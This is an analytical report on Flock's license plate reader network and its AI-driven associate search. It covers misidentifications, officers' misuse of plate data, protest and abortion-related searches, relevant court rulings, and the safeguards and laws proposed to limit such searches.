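The firm found 27 cases, a tiny number beside the 20 billion plate reads a month that Flock claims in its marketing, but it drew them from news reports and court records and thinks it missed many. It knows of only one place that regularly published its errors, the village of Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert. Roseville's police, by contrast, reported that none of their many misreads led to a stop or arrest. So checking can work, at least when police only have to compare a photograph with a plate number.

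Checks seem more likely to fail when they are harder to do. In October 2025, a crash on Interstate 4 in Florida killed three people, and witnesses said a Dodge Durango was involved. Fox News' *Innocent woman says police use of Flock camera led to 13 days* (2026) reports that a Flock camera recorded Lindsey Isaacs's black Durango about three miles from the scene at 9:51 p.m., and that the crash happened at around 9:53. She would have had to average about 90 miles an hour to get there in time. The distance and times are approximate, and drivers do speed, so this didn't rule her out. But her car had no obvious collision damage, and she had a receipt showing where she had been. She spent 13 days in jail before prosecutors dropped all eight felony charges, and investigators later arrested another woman.

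Senator Josh Hawley raised concerns about the presumption of innocence at a September 2026 Senate hearing where Isaacs testified, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026).

Two other cases on the Institute for Justice's list involve guilt by association more directly. In Redmond, Washington, officers detained a suspect's father because data in Flock's system wrongly linked him to his son's car. In San Diego, police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking, and Flock's software found a similar car that had been five miles away at the time. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one of the passengers spent nearly a month in jail, apparently because they had been riding in that car.

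Checking whether someone is really an associate is harder than any of this, because a photograph can't show it. If officers sometimes skip a check that takes seconds, they may not reliably do one that takes days.

### When company amounts to probable cause

Under US law, police need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that this particular individual committed a crime. Being near a suspect does not meet that standard by itself.

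In United States v. Di Re (1948), the Supreme Court ruled that investigators had unlawfully arrested a car passenger. An informer had told them that he would buy counterfeit gasoline ration coupons from a man named Buttitta. They found the informer in Buttitta's car, holding coupons, with Di Re in the front passenger seat. They arrested Di Re too and found more coupons on him. The Court reasoned that the informer had accused only Buttitta, and that an innocent passenger might well be present at a meeting in daylight on a public street.

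In Ybarra v. Illinois (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin, but they also searched the customers and found heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The Court held that a person's "mere propinquity" to suspects does not give police probable cause to search that person.

The dentist has an even stronger argument than Di Re or Ybarra. Di Re sat beside the suspect and Ybarra was in the same bar, but the dentist was in a different car on a public road, up to two minutes away. An associate listing alone should therefore fall well short of probable cause.

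Maryland v. Pringle (2003) limits this protection. An officer stopped a car at about three in the morning and found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back-seat armrest. None of the three men inside would say who owned the drugs or money, so the officer arrested all of them. The Court unanimously upheld the arrest of Pringle, the front-seat passenger. It reasoned that people in a small car, unlike customers in a public tavern, are often involved in something together. It also noted that no informer had singled out one of the men as the culprit.

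A prosecutor could argue that a convoy resembles Pringle's car. That comparison would be somewhat persuasive if three vehicles drove together from one burglary to the next at three in the morning. It would be hardly persuasive for cars that share a road at rush hour, because that traffic is much more like Ybarra's tavern. Courts don't seem to have ruled yet on an associate ranking made by an AI tool.

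Police need only reasonable suspicion for a brief stop, which takes less evidence than an arrest, and an association can contribute to it alongside other facts. In Kansas v. Glover (2020), the Court allowed an officer to assume that a vehicle's registered owner was driving it, unless something suggested otherwise. Glover's license had been revoked, which gave the officer a reason to stop his truck. The dentist's listing is a much weaker reason, but an officer who combined it with an old arrest record and a late-night drive near a burglary might persuade a judge that the stop was justified.

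These rulings cover stops, searches and arrests. Whether police need a warrant to search stored location data is a separate question. The rulings don't prevent a detective from running a background check on the dentist or asking the receptionist about a burglary, and for some people, questioning alone could do lasting damage. Elser, who works in finance, feared for her career in a case about a $25 package.

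## Can it "be targeted against anyone"?

Police could run an associate search on almost any car that regularly passes Flock cameras, so the warning describes the software almost accurately. It is less clear whether they would run one on people who have done nothing wrong. There are no public reports of a misused associate search, but officers have used ordinary plate searches to follow former partners, look for protesters and find a woman who had an abortion.

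Alex Marthews of Restore the Fourth gave this warning in an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation, in response to WIRED's findings. Kresak published it on August 29, 2026, and it doesn't seem to come from WIRED's article. Marthews argued that "Governments change, ideologies change, state enemies change", so nobody who sets up such a system can be sure they won't be its target in ten years.

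His example was Calvary Chapel San Jose, a California church that kept holding indoor services in defiance of COVID rules. According to Marthews, the government later used phone-location data to monitor who was there. Kresak gives only his account, which doesn't specify whether the data identified individual worshippers or only counted them. A headcount would be enough to show that a church had broken a limit on gatherings. An associate search would produce something much closer to a list of phones, which could reveal who was praying there.

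The example appeals to a different audience from most criticism of Flock, which concerns immigrants, protesters and abortion. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner similarly argues from the right that a network of plate readers would have made churchgoers and anti-lockdown protesters far easier to track.

Deleting plate reads quickly would only partly answer Marthews. A government elected in 2036 couldn't search reads that Flock had deleted in 2026, but it would inherit the cameras, the software and police officers who knew how to use them.

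Drivers may be targeted even without a change of government, because police can search cameras far outside their own area. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told MPR News (2026) that a town's cameras can end up being used to enforce rules against things that are legal in that town.

### Which cars could be a target?

Any plate the cameras have recorded could be a target. Officers can search Flock's records by typing in a plate and don't need a warrant, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Unless Flock's servers apply stricter checks to OS Investigate, an officer could enter the plate of a neighbor who isn't suspected of any crime.

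"Anyone" is still an exaggeration. A driver who rarely passes a camera might never reach three co-occurrences with any other car, which would leave the list empty. People who walk, cycle or ride in someone else's car don't appear under their own names. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) relies on these limits when it suggests that protesters consider carpooling, taking public transportation or parking a little further away.

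Each search can also list up to 20 vehicles besides the target's, and police don't need to suspect any of their drivers. Even people who obey the law can't control which cars are near them on the road or whether a friend becomes a target.

### What people with access have done

The Washington Post found at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. Investigators or prosecutors said 26 of the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

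Search logs show that the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. He texted Bakely about her trips, sometimes within minutes. He was arrested in November 2025 and died before trial. In San Jose, officials said an officer had searched for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she was (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*).

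A much larger tally is the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). It had 170 incidents in late August, 57 of them in Georgia, according to Jarrett (2026), in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*, and later grew to 279. The published figures count different things:

| Source | Period | Count | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Washington Post | Up to early August 2026 | At least 50 | Officers charged with or accused of unauthorized use |
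| Jarrett, from the Institute for Justice database | Up to August 26, 2026 | 170 | Incidents, including camera errors |
| Institute for Justice | Up to late 2026 | 279 | The same, in a later version |
| EFF | December 2024 to October 2025 | Hundreds | Searches connected with protests, whether or not they broke a rule |

The database includes cases involving dispatchers and other civilian staff, wrongful stops, and cameras whose owners officials couldn't identify. Each person gets a separate entry, so five officers in Albany, Georgia, account for five incidents. Some entries are minor, such as one for a deputy who was demoted for searching for himself. Others are far more serious but still count as one incident each, such as the entry for an officer in Lufkin, Texas, who allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

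Much of the rise from 170 to 279 probably reflects closer scrutiny rather than more misuse, because departments began auditing their logs and reporters began asking for them. A deputy in Pinellas County, Florida, was arrested after journalists noticed unusual patterns in the audit data. Georgia's large share may also be a poor measure of police misuse there, because Georgia is one of at least eight states that have made plate reader misuse a crime, and arrests are easier to find than quiet reprimands.

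David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a Flock investor, told the Post that the number of cases was "infinitesimally small". Flock has 140,000 active users, so 46 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, but that counts only the people who were caught. An earlier analysis, the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, found that, of dozens of cases, internal investigations had first uncovered only a few. Most came to light after a victim complained, and victims who never learn of the searches can't complain. The true rate must be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

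These officers were mostly breaking their departments' rules. Marthews's warning is mainly about governments, so searches that officers ran as part of their work are better evidence for it.

EFF examined more than 12 million Flock searches by over 3,900 agencies. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only "protest" as the reason. Police in Tempe, Arizona, seem to have looked for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period. The California Highway Patrol logged dozens of searches in one day about an "operation" by Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group that uses civil disobedience.

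EFF accepts that some of the protest-related searches may have concerned real crimes, and a few were meant to protect protesters. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to cause harm at protests. The hundreds of protest-related searches were fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those examined. But about a fifth of all the searches gave only a vague reason, such as "investigation", so we can't tell from the data how many others concerned protests.

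EFF also found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyping terms for Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime, Techdirt reports. In a 2025 webinar, Flock taught police how to monitor the No Kings protests against the Trump administration using its technology and their own databases, according to 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (2026).

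In the clearest example of one government's law reaching into another's territory, a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,345 cameras for a woman in May 2025. Some of the cameras were in Illinois and Washington, where state law protects access to abortion. The logged reason was "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said deputies were worried about her safety, and Flock said they were looking for a missing person.

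Records that EFF obtained contradict both accounts. In a sworn affidavit, the lead detective described a "death investigation" of a fetus and said deputies had asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. The prosecutors said no. The partner who reported her was later charged over an alleged assault on her. In his report, the sergeant said he wanted to check on her welfare, but he wrote it almost a month later, after the search had become a national controversy.

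In all of these cases, officers seem to have run ordinary searches for a known plate or a type of vehicle. The cases show that some people with access will use plate reads against partners, protesters or patients, but not that anyone has used an associate ranking this way. Flock has sold convoy searches for years, though, so such misuse could have gone unnoticed.

An associate search would also give a stalker a list of cars that cameras had recorded near the victim's. Bakely's former boyfriend once wrongly suspected that she had gone to see a man. An associate list would have given him up to 20 cars to suspect, most of them perhaps belonging to strangers. Some of the women who spoke to the Post began driving relatives' cars to avoid being tracked, but an associate search could defeat that precaution. If a woman borrowed her mother's car, a search on her new partner's plate might list it.

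### What a search would show about a group

Outside a church on Sunday morning, most of the listed cars could belong to members of the congregation, whereas on a busy commuter road most belong to strangers. Suppose 100 other cars go to the same service as the target, and one camera covers the way in and another the way out. If everyone's arrival and departure times vary independently around the same averages, with a standard deviation of five minutes, each car has a 22% chance of passing within two minutes of the target at each camera.

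Over four Sundays, each car would have eight chances to co-occur, and about one in four, or roughly 25 cars, would do so at least three times. That is more than enough to fill the list. An officer who then ran the search on each of those cars could identify much of the congregation in a few rounds. With only seven days of records, one service would give at most two co-occurrences, so no car would qualify unless the congregation also met midweek or passed more cameras.

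These links would be real, because the drivers do belong to the same congregation. Better accuracy protects people from accidental false suspicion but makes this kind of exposure worse.

A single demonstration is harder to map, since most participants would pass a given camera only once or twice. Its organizers are easier to find if they drive to a meeting every week. Direct Action Everywhere's annual gathering in California would be easier still to map. According to EFF, participants typically leave early in the morning and drive across the state to a secret protest site. If police knew one participant's plate, they could use an associate search along the route to list the other cars within hours.

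A reporter's sources are also at risk, because a list that is very poor evidence on its own can be quite useful to someone who already has a short list of suspects. Suppose a police chief wants to know who is leaking documents and runs a search on the reporter's car. The results might contain 19 strangers and one detective who met the reporter in the same parking garage three times. The chief can't tell from the ranking which of the 20 is the source, but can compare their plates with those in the staff parking lot.

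US law has protected private association since NAACP v. Alabama (1958). Alabama was trying to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organization, and a state court ordered the group to hand over its members' names and addresses. When the group withheld the names of ordinary members, the court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the group, reasoning that forced disclosure would probably discourage people from joining, because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats. The Court also rejected Alabama's argument that the state wasn't responsible for this pressure because it came from private citizens.

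Police with an associate search could assemble a rough membership list without asking the group, which might never know there was anything to challenge. It isn't clear how far the 1958 ruling would help, because it concerned an order to hand over names, not observation of public roads. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge from people who said Army surveillance of political activity had discouraged them from speaking, because they hadn't shown any more specific harm. A congregation would therefore have a stronger case if it could prove that police had searched for its members and used the results against them.

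### The case for giving police the tool

Langley defends the cameras as a trade-off. In an April 2026 TED Talk, he acknowledged cases of misuse, including one like Bakely's, and weighed them against the more than one million criminal investigations that Flock says it helped with in the previous year, according to The Washington Post. Kresak reports that Langley also told Fox News the country should prioritize "compromise" between safety and privacy.

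The benefits are real in at least some cases. Police credited Flock as a primary tool in finding the alleged gunman in the December 2025 mass shooting at Brown University, according to The Marshall Project (2026). The million investigations that Flock supported are much weaker evidence, because police may not have solved them, or may have been able to solve them without Flock. In 2025, an oversight board in Oak Park, Illinois, found no evidence that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any local crime investigation, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). The cameras may therefore make little difference to most of a village's cases, even if they are very valuable in a manhunt.

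None of these figures measures what an associate ranking would add. Police can already search for a known plate, and could still do so if Flock never released OS Investigate. A fair assessment would compare the extra cases the ranking helps solve with the extra people it exposes, but there doesn't seem to be public data on either.

The serving officer who told WIRED that police should use every available tool has a reasonable point about serious crimes. If a kidnapper has switched cars, the vehicles traveling with the first one could be the best lead police have. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and technology companies, told the Post that most needs for plate information are urgent and that waiting for a warrant could delay a response to a threat. That argument is convincing for a kidnapping, but much less so for a ranking built from weeks of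 commuting, when the detective could usually wait a few hours for a warrant.

Langley also said that the Georgia police chief was probably a bad person who would have done this "one way or another". This has some support, since The Associated Press found hundreds of cases of officers misusing official databases a decade ago, according to The Marshall Project. But a bad officer can do more harm with plate reads, which can show when someone left home and where the car went next, than with a vehicle registration record, which gives a home address.

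Search logs are the strongest part of Flock's defense, because they can expose an officer who would otherwise go unnoticed. In April 2026, Flock introduced an optional feature that scans the logs for suspicious activity, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. It flagged signs of misconduct in Albany, Georgia, and the police department fired five officers. All five were arrested in July, according to the Institute for Justice. About a quarter of agencies had turned the feature on by August, a company spokesman told the Post.

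The feature seems well suited to catching stalkers, who tend to search for the same plate repeatedly. An associate search might not stand out, because a single query can return 20 vehicles. It also wouldn't necessarily catch a search that a department considers legitimate. Both Texas searches had a valid case number.

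## Which laws and safeguards would limit an associate search?

Few existing rules would clearly stop an officer from running an associate search. Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to search stored plate reads, and none seems to have ruled on an associate search. Flock designed its latest safeguards mainly to catch officers who misuse the system, so those safeguards would do little to protect a stranger whom a legitimate search lists as an associate.

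### Do police need a warrant for stored plate reads?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a judge's warrant to search for evidence of a crime. These rules apply only to what courts count as a "search", usually an intrusion on something people reasonably expect to stay private. In United States v. Knotts (1983), the Supreme Court held that drivers have no such expectation about their movements from place to place on public roads.

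Carpenter v. United States (2018) limited that idea. Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court held, five to four, that this was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements".

Two years later, Massachusetts' highest court applied this reasoning to plate readers in Commonwealth v. McCarthy. Police had tracked a suspected drug dealer with four cameras on two bridges to Cape Cod. The court held that this was not a search because the four cameras revealed too little, but that using enough cameras in enough places would be one. It also reasoned that a camera near a home or place of worship reveals more about a person's associations than one on a highway.

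In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), two residents challenged the 176 Flock cameras that police operate in Norfolk, Virginia. In four and a half months, the cameras had photographed one resident's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. Federal judge Mark Davis ruled for the city in January 2026. He accepted that a network of plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but found that Norfolk's had not yet done so. The residents' lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* with the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in April.

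The Supreme Court then decided *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a geofence warrant to get Google's location records for phones within 150 meters of the building. They received about two hours of data on Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. The government argued that two hours was too little to count as a search. The Court disagreed 6–3, reasoning that even brief monitoring can reveal a person's family, political and religious associations.

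The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged that court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. The Fourth Circuit also has the Norfolk appeal, which was still pending in October. Neither case seems to have produced a decision by early December.

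Trial judges have already drawn opposite conclusions from Chatrie. On October 1, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence in a methamphetamine case against Melisa Kyle, holding that a sheriff's deputy needed a warrant to search Flock's national database, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*. The deputy had run the search mainly because Kyle's car had a California plate, and found more than 50 sightings across several states in a month. He had typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026).

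In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. He described the database as a set of snapshots of cars on public roads and refused to speculate about what Flock's system might do in the future, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). Most courts have agreed with Lewis. The day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit against San Jose's plate readers under the state constitution. No appeals court had found Flock cameras unconstitutional by July, according to *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (WV MetroNews, 2026).

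The best argument against requiring a warrant is that plate reads are much less detailed than phone records. Google recorded a phone's location about 720 times a day, and the cell towers in *Carpenter* recorded one about 101 times a day. Norfolk's cameras recorded each resident's car two or three times a day. People also carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. Flock emphasizes this difference in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025), describing plate reads as separate observations at fixed points.

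The argument for a warrant is that the cameras record everyone in advance, so police can look back at the movements of someone they had no reason to suspect at the time. Hill also pointed out that phones, like cars, move in public places where anyone can see their owners. In a brief supporting the Norfolk residents, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) objects to police combining plate reads with other data to infer people's identities. WIRED found something similar in OS Investigate.

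Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, expects judges to move toward holding either that Flock searches always require Fourth Amendment protection or that they never do on public roads. In a lecture that Stanford Law School published as *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, he argues that either position would be coherent. A rule based on the number of cameras would encourage police to stay just below the limit, and a rule against combining records would be hard to apply because detectives have always combined information. Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, heard arguments about plate readers in early October.

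### What about the companions?

None of these rulings settles whether police may search for a target's companions. Kyle's case concerned her own car's history. Davis considered only the functions Norfolk used and set aside any others Flock might offer elsewhere. But Norfolk officers could already look up every photograph one camera took in a chosen period, which is enough to build an associate list by hand.

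Chatrie is a closer comparison because police there started with a place and looked for unknown people. Their warrant application mentioned finding possible accomplices. An August 2026 ruling is closer still. In that case, a federal judge in Mississippi held that warrants for "tower dumps" were unconstitutional. A tower dump gives police the records of every phone that used a cell tower during a certain period. An associate search similarly collects the plates that a camera recorded around the time of each sighting of the target, then keeps the ones that recur.

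The legal test that courts choose could matter more to the companions than to the target. Suppose police search for the blue hatchback's associates and find the commuter who passed camera A three times. If police need a warrant only when they collect a large amount of data about one person, three sightings probably won't be enough to require one. If courts instead follow the Chatrie majority, which rejected a minimum amount for phone data, the commuter has a much better argument that police needed a warrant.

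The hatchback's driver probably couldn't make that argument for the commuter. In Rakas v. Illinois (1978), the Supreme Court held that defendants can't get evidence excluded by showing that police violated someone else's Fourth Amendment rights. The commuter could object if charged, or could sue, but would first have to learn about the search. In the Norfolk case, the City of Norfolk (2026) argued that the residents had no standing to challenge searches for their plates because police had never run one outside the lawsuit.

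A warrant for the hatchback's records also wouldn't necessarily justify examining other drivers' records. Being near a suspect doesn't by itself give police probable cause, so a judge might reasonably ask why they need the names of 20 other drivers. Google's procedure in Chatrie suggests a compromise, since the company first gave police data without names and identified people only after police had narrowed the list. In a concurring opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that no judge had supervised the narrowing, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). For an associate search, a judge could review the sightings before police match any plates to owners.

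### Flock's August 2026 safeguards

Flock announced several new controls on August 13, 2026. Those most relevant to an associate search, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, are:

- a default storage period of seven days instead of 30
- a case code for every search, except in emergencies
- automatic lockouts for users whose activity meets Flock's criteria for abnormal behavior
- compulsory use by police of Audit Assistance, the log-scanning feature, by the end of 2026
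- new ways for an agency to limit what others can use its plate reads for

It is unclear how much of this Flock has put in place since August. The deadline for Audit Assistance is a few weeks away, and many of the changes will work only if police departments enforce them.

The search that listed the dentist's wagon is a useful test of these controls. Suppose it returned 20 cars in all.

The shorter storage period would help the dentist most, because less data means fewer chance matches. It may not hinder police much, since Flock says about 90% of searches take place within a week of the data's collection. If data were kept for 48 hours, as the ACLU recommends, a stranger who passed one camera near the hatchback once each morning could have at most two co-occurrences and would stay off the list. But an agency can choose a longer period.

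Flock also announced Evidence Mode, which preserves data when an officer ties a search to a case number. In *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, the ACLU warns that this could undo the benefit if Flock preserves everything a search examines rather than only the results police identify as possible evidence. On a road as busy as the one in the Dorset study, about 95 vehicles pass in any four minutes, so if a camera there recorded the hatchback on five mornings, the software would have to examine about 475 other reads. Flock might keep all of them indefinitely, only those of the 20 listed cars, or only the few the detective marked as evidence.

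Requiring case codes could make this worse. If a case code counts as a case number for Evidence Mode, almost every search would preserve data.

The code would connect the hatchback to a burglary case, but it might not give a separate reason for looking at each of the 20 cars. The detective could probably use the same code to run a background check on the dentist. The ACLU doubts that Flock can check the reasons officers enter, because Flock's earlier filter accepted "hehehe". Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, recommends that supervisors compare each reason with the case file. That would work for the hatchback, which should appear in the file, but not for the dentist's wagon, because the search is meant to find cars that aren't in the file yet.

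An audit log has a similar gap. Atstupenas says a log should show who searched for what, when and why. A log that met this standard could contain the hatchback's plate but none of the 20 results. If the dentist later asked whether police had looked at the wagon, an auditor who searched the log for its plate would find nothing. Recording the results would fix this but would also create another lasting record linking the dentist to a burglary suspect. Letting only auditors see the recorded results would reduce that risk.

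A single associate search probably wouldn't trigger Audit Assistance or a lockout. If the AI model then searched for the associates of each listed car, Flock's system might count 21 searches within a minute and lock the account, or it might count the whole conversation as one search. The ACLU wants an independent evaluation of the audit tool, because the number of officers it has caught doesn't show how many it missed.

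Limits on sharing could prevent some searches altogether. In Flock's example, one city lets another search its cameras for stolen vehicles or violent crimes but not for immigration enforcement. A city could presumably refuse burglary searches as well, but the limit would work only if the detective gave the real reason for the search. An option to allow ordinary plate searches but refuse associate searches would be more useful, but Flock doesn't seem to have announced one.

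These controls also might not apply to OS Investigate, which Flock calls a separate product. The storage limit would affect it if it uses the same database, because no tool can search reads that Flock has deleted. The other controls would work only if Flock applies them to each function that the AI model calls, and the exposed files don't show whether it does.

### Federal and state measures

Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, has proposed a bill that addresses OS Investigate more directly than any court ruling. He told Kresak that his PRIVACY Act would prohibit federal agencies from using the output of applications like OS Investigate without a warrant. It would also generally limit them to keeping the camera data for 30 days. But most of Flock's police customers are local, and the warrant rule, as Self describes it, wouldn't cover them. The bill doesn't seem to have become law,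 and supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, has a separate bill on funding. Conditions on federal grants could apply to local departments that Self's warrant rule would not cover, but only if those departments want the money.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a subcommittee investigation of Flock's cameras in late August 2026, and a Senate hearing followed in September. The investigation can produce evidence about how the tool works, but it can't restrict searches unless Congress or Flock acts on that evidence. It is unclear when the subcommittee will publish its findings.

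State rules have moved faster, mostly by limiting storage and sharing:

| State | Measure | Effect on an associate search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | A law in force since July 2025; Norfolk now generally keeps reads for 21 days and shares them only with Virginia agencies | Fewer chance matches than with 30 days, and no cameras from other states |
| Missouri | A September 2026 executive order requiring a "legitimate purpose", monthly audits and deletion within 30 days unless a read is tied to an active investigation | Little change to the list itself, but a better chance of catching misuse |
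| Wyoming | A bill that lawmakers considered in autumn 2026, requiring deletion within three minutes unless the plate is relevant to an investigation or a violation | Practically no stored sightings of unknown companions |

In the commuter model, keeping only 21 days of records would reduce a stranger's chance of qualifying from 39% to about 23%. Wyoming's proposal would be much stricter. Police could keep the hatchback's reads if it was under investigation, but the dentist's would be deleted before a pattern could form. Law professor Andrew Ferguson told Security Management that New Hampshire already deletes plate reads within minutes.

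None of these state measures, as reported, mentions association or pattern searches, so what counts as a legitimate purpose in Missouri is open to dispute. The detective clearly has a legitimate purpose for searching the hatchback's plate, but it is less clear whether that purpose covers every driver who passed nearby.

Penalties also vary. The San Jose officer who told his cousin an accuser's location lost his job but didn't face criminal charges. Lartey reports that the lack of charges was due at least partly to California's laws on unauthorized searches, which don't currently cover plate reader data. Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, wants legislators to turn his order into law and add serious consequences for violations.

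### Which remedy fits which problem?

False links and misuse need different remedies. A stricter rule for counting shared sightings can keep strangers off the list of associates, but it won't stop an officer from looking up a former partner's friends. Requiring a warrant can prevent that misuse, although three shared sightings on a commuter road would still be weak evidence that two drivers know each other.

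| Remedy | Effect on false links | Effect on misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A warrant | Small, unless the judge also reviews the results | Large |
| Use only in an open case | Small | Moderate |
| Published error rates | Large if police act on them | None |
| Stricter thresholds | Large | Almost none |
| A ban on associate searches | Ends them | Ends this kind of misuse, but not ordinary plate searches |

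James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, told Kresak that warrants are the most important safeguard because police would have to justify AI-assisted searches. A warrant also requires approval from someone outside the police department. In the Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion, deputies had a valid case number, but to get a warrant they would have had to tell a judge what crime they were investigating and why her location would be evidence of it. Courts already make exceptions for emergencies, so a warrant requirement wouldn't have to delay the search for a kidnapper.

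George Cheng, the chief executive of Code Four, which sells AI software to police, told Kresak that police should analyze evidence they already have in a case, not search the public to generate suspects. This rule would also suit his business, because Code Four's product works on records from open cases. If the rule required only an open case, it would allow an associate search on the hatchback, because the burglary case is open. Also limiting police to evidence already in the file would rule out almost every associate search, because the software searches the public.

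Cheng's other proposals would help expose false links. He wants AI tools to cite their sources and record whether a machine or a person did each piece of work. The detective could then see that the "associate" label came from two cars passing the same camera on several mornings. A defense lawyer could check this too, if prosecutors handed over the record.

Published error rates would be useful only if they measured how often the search links drivers who don't know each other. Flock says people flag only nine in every million of its vehicle alerts as inaccurate, a figure Security Management couldn't verify. Even if correct, that figure covers alerts about particular vehicles, not links between drivers. Flock would also have to report false links separately for busy and quiet roads.

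A stricter threshold is probably the easiest change, but a higher fixed number wouldn't work everywhere. In the commuter model, an officer needed about nine co-occurrences to be fairly sure of finding the real companion, but with only seven days of records, a companion who passes one camera once each workday can't have more than five. A minimum that rises with traffic would protect strangers better, but it wouldn't protect a church's members or a reporter's sources, whose links to the target are real.

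A ban would avoid that problem, but police would lose some useful leads. More than 80 communities have rejected Flock or backed out of their contracts, according to Ferguson, and a town without cameras adds no sightings to an associate search. Legislators could instead ban only the ranking and still allow ordinary plate searches. They would then have to decide whether an officer may still download every photograph from a camera and count the recurring plates with other software.
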